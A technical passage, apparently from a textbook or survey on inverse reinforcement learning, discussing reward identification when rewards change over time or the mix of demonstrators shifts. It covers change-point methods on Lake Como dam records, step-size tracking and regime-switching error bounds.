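So far the demonstrator's behaviour has changed while the reward stayed the same. If the reward can change too, ambiguity gets worse. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the formula for compatible rewards at step $t$ of an episode,

$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a],$$

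which now has one free number for every state at every step. Setting all of them to zero gives $r_t=\log\pi_t$, so a reward that may change at every step can explain any behaviour whatsoever. The changes in behaviour don't show that the reward has changed, either. A driver with a fixed reward may stop bothering to change lanes near the end of a trip, because little of the trip remains to benefit from it.

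Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. Their algorithm finds the longest stretch at the end of the episode that a single reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps until it reaches the start. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. The published proof adjusts the reward at only one step, which would itself be a change of reward. The result still holds, because adding the same function of the state to $\nu_t$ at every step of a stretch changes the reward by the same amount throughout, so whether one reward fits the stretch doesn't depend on what comes after it.

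The method needs the policy at every step, but a single recording shows only one action per step. It suits changes that recur at the same point in every episode, such as a bus lane that opens at nine each morning. Shehab and colleagues extend the approach to policies estimated from finite samples.

The operator of the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy has to balance flood control on the shore against the demand for water downstream, and daily records cover 1946 to 2010. A single reward learned from all 65 years has weights of 0.47 on flood control, 0.34 on water demand and 0.19 on drought risk. When a change-point algorithm treats each year as a trajectory and is allowed five periods, the flood weight is 0.33 for 1960 to 1988 and 0.94 for 1989 to 2002. From 2003 it is close to zero, and drought risk has a weight of 0.59.

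These periods fit the history of the lake, which had its highest recorded level in 1987 and severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the analysts chose the number of periods partly because five made historical sense, and the 1989 change came two years after the flood. The last period contains only eight yearly trajectories from one dam, and the weights have no error bounds. The 0.47 for all years together does not describe either of the last two periods.

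Change-point methods analyze a complete record after the fact. To follow a reward as it changes, an estimator has to discount old data as new data arrive, and a constant step size is a simple way to do this. For an average, the update is $\hat x\leftarrow\hat x+\mu(x-\hat x)$, which gives each observation a little less weight than the next. For the drifting two-lane driver, the best step size is about $\mu=0.085$, and the error is 0.038, the same as with the best window.

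Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses reward learning with a constant step size. The observer watches other agents learn and receives noisy gradients, which show the direction in which the expected reward rises at the parameter values the agents try. The estimator moves randomly with a bias toward higher reward, so under a fixed reward function $R$ it visits a point $\alpha$ with a frequency proportional to $e^{\beta R(\alpha)}$, where $\beta$ is a chosen constant. The logarithm of these frequencies gives the shape of $R$.

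In the tracking analysis, $R$ jumps between a finite number of versions, with a probability per step proportional to $\eta$. The outcome depends on how $\eta$ compares with the step size $\mu$:

- If $\eta$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the estimator behaves as if the reward were constant.
- If they are of the same order, the direction of the push changes with each jump.
- If $\eta$ is much larger than $\mu$, the estimator responds only to the long-run average of the versions.

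This result concerns the reward itself, but only in the limit as the step size goes to zero, and it doesn't give the error after a given number of observations. "Tracking" also overstates what happens in the intermediate case, because the visit frequencies need time to settle after each jump and reflect a mix of several rewards if the next jump comes about as quickly as they settle. In addition, most demonstration datasets contain states and actions, not gradients.

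### A different mix of demonstrators

The mix of demonstrators in a population can change even if no individual does. In one dataset, ten people each completed 50 drives of 40 seconds in a traffic simulator. A clustering algorithm grouped them by their inferred reward weights. Three kept to the right except to overtake, five rarely used the right lane and mostly cared about speed, and the other two were each in their own group. A reward fitted to all ten would reflect the wrong mix if most people in a later pool kept right.

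For two groups, the effect of a changed mix has an exact formula. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be a learned policy's error rates on the two groups, $\pi$ the second group's share in the data and $q$ its share in future. Then

$$R_{\text{future}}-R_{\text{data}}=(q-\pi)(R_1-R_0).$$

If a policy mispredicts 5% of decisions by drivers who keep right and 25% of decisions by fast drivers, its error rate rises from 15% to 21% when the share of fast drivers rises from 50% to 80%. The mix of drivers doesn't affect the error rate if the policy predicts both groups equally well.

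Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, builds a bound on this identity for an environment that switches between a calm and a crisis regime. Let $p$ be the probability that a crisis begins in the next step, given that the present is calm. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{future}}\le\hat R+2\mathcal C+3\sqrt{\frac{(\ln(nC)+2)\ln(2/\delta)}{2ng}}+|p-\pi|\,(D+\kappa).$$

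Here $\hat R$ is the error rate on the $n$ training observations, $\mathcal C$ measures how rich the class of candidates is, $g$ is the sum of the two switching probabilities, and $C$ is the inverse of the rarer regime's long-run share. $D$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different the regimes are relative to the class of candidates, and $\kappa$ is the smallest total error that a single candidate can achieve on both regimes. The bound limits prediction error, so a reward learner could use it for the policy that a reward induces, but it doesn't limit the error in the reward.

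The square-root term comes from blocking and is large when regimes last long. If crises begin with probability 0.01 per step and end with probability 0.04, 10,000 observations are only guaranteed to count as 39 blocks, and the square-root term is 0.65 at 95% confidence. The last term doesn't shrink with more data or depend on the direction of the change. In this example the long-run share of crises is 20%, so $|p-\pi|$ is 0.19, even though the next step is much less likely to be a crisis than a typical step in the data.

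If the training data contain no crisis, the learner can't infer which of several possible behaviours will occur in one, so some penalty proportional to $pD$ is unavoidable, however large the dataset.

Poudel tested the penalty on 25 years of prices from ten stock indices, training on eight years and testing on the next two. When Poudel computed the penalty from the share of crisis days that followed, its correlation with the size of the performance gap was 0.73. With only the information in the training data, the correlation was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero. The higher correlation is partly a result of how the gap was calculated. Poudel used error rates from the test period, so by the identity above the gap contains the factor $|q-\pi|$, as does the penalty. The lower correlation is more informative for prediction. Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart, but the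 frequency of future crises could not be predicted from the training data.

When the future mix of groups is unknown, one can still report a range for the overall error. This error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it is lowest and highest at the extreme mixes. In the driving example, it is between 11% and 21% if the share of fast drivers stays between 30% and 80%, and between 5% and 25% for any mix. The range requires a separate error estimate for each group, and under the two-level model, the precision of each estimate depends on the number of people recorded in that group. The range also assumes that each group keeps behaving as before.

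For learning the reward itself, intersecting constraints avoids the need to know the proportions of different demonstrators. Kim and colleagues prove that their set of surviving rewards never grows as they add demonstrators, and they give the exact conditions under which a new demonstrator shrinks it. Fifty more drivers with the same behaviour and the same declared limit would leave the set unchanged but would pull an average towards themselves. This method works only while all the drivers share one reward. If the reward has changed between an old group and a new one, their constraints can conflict, and the intersection may exclude the current reward or be empty.
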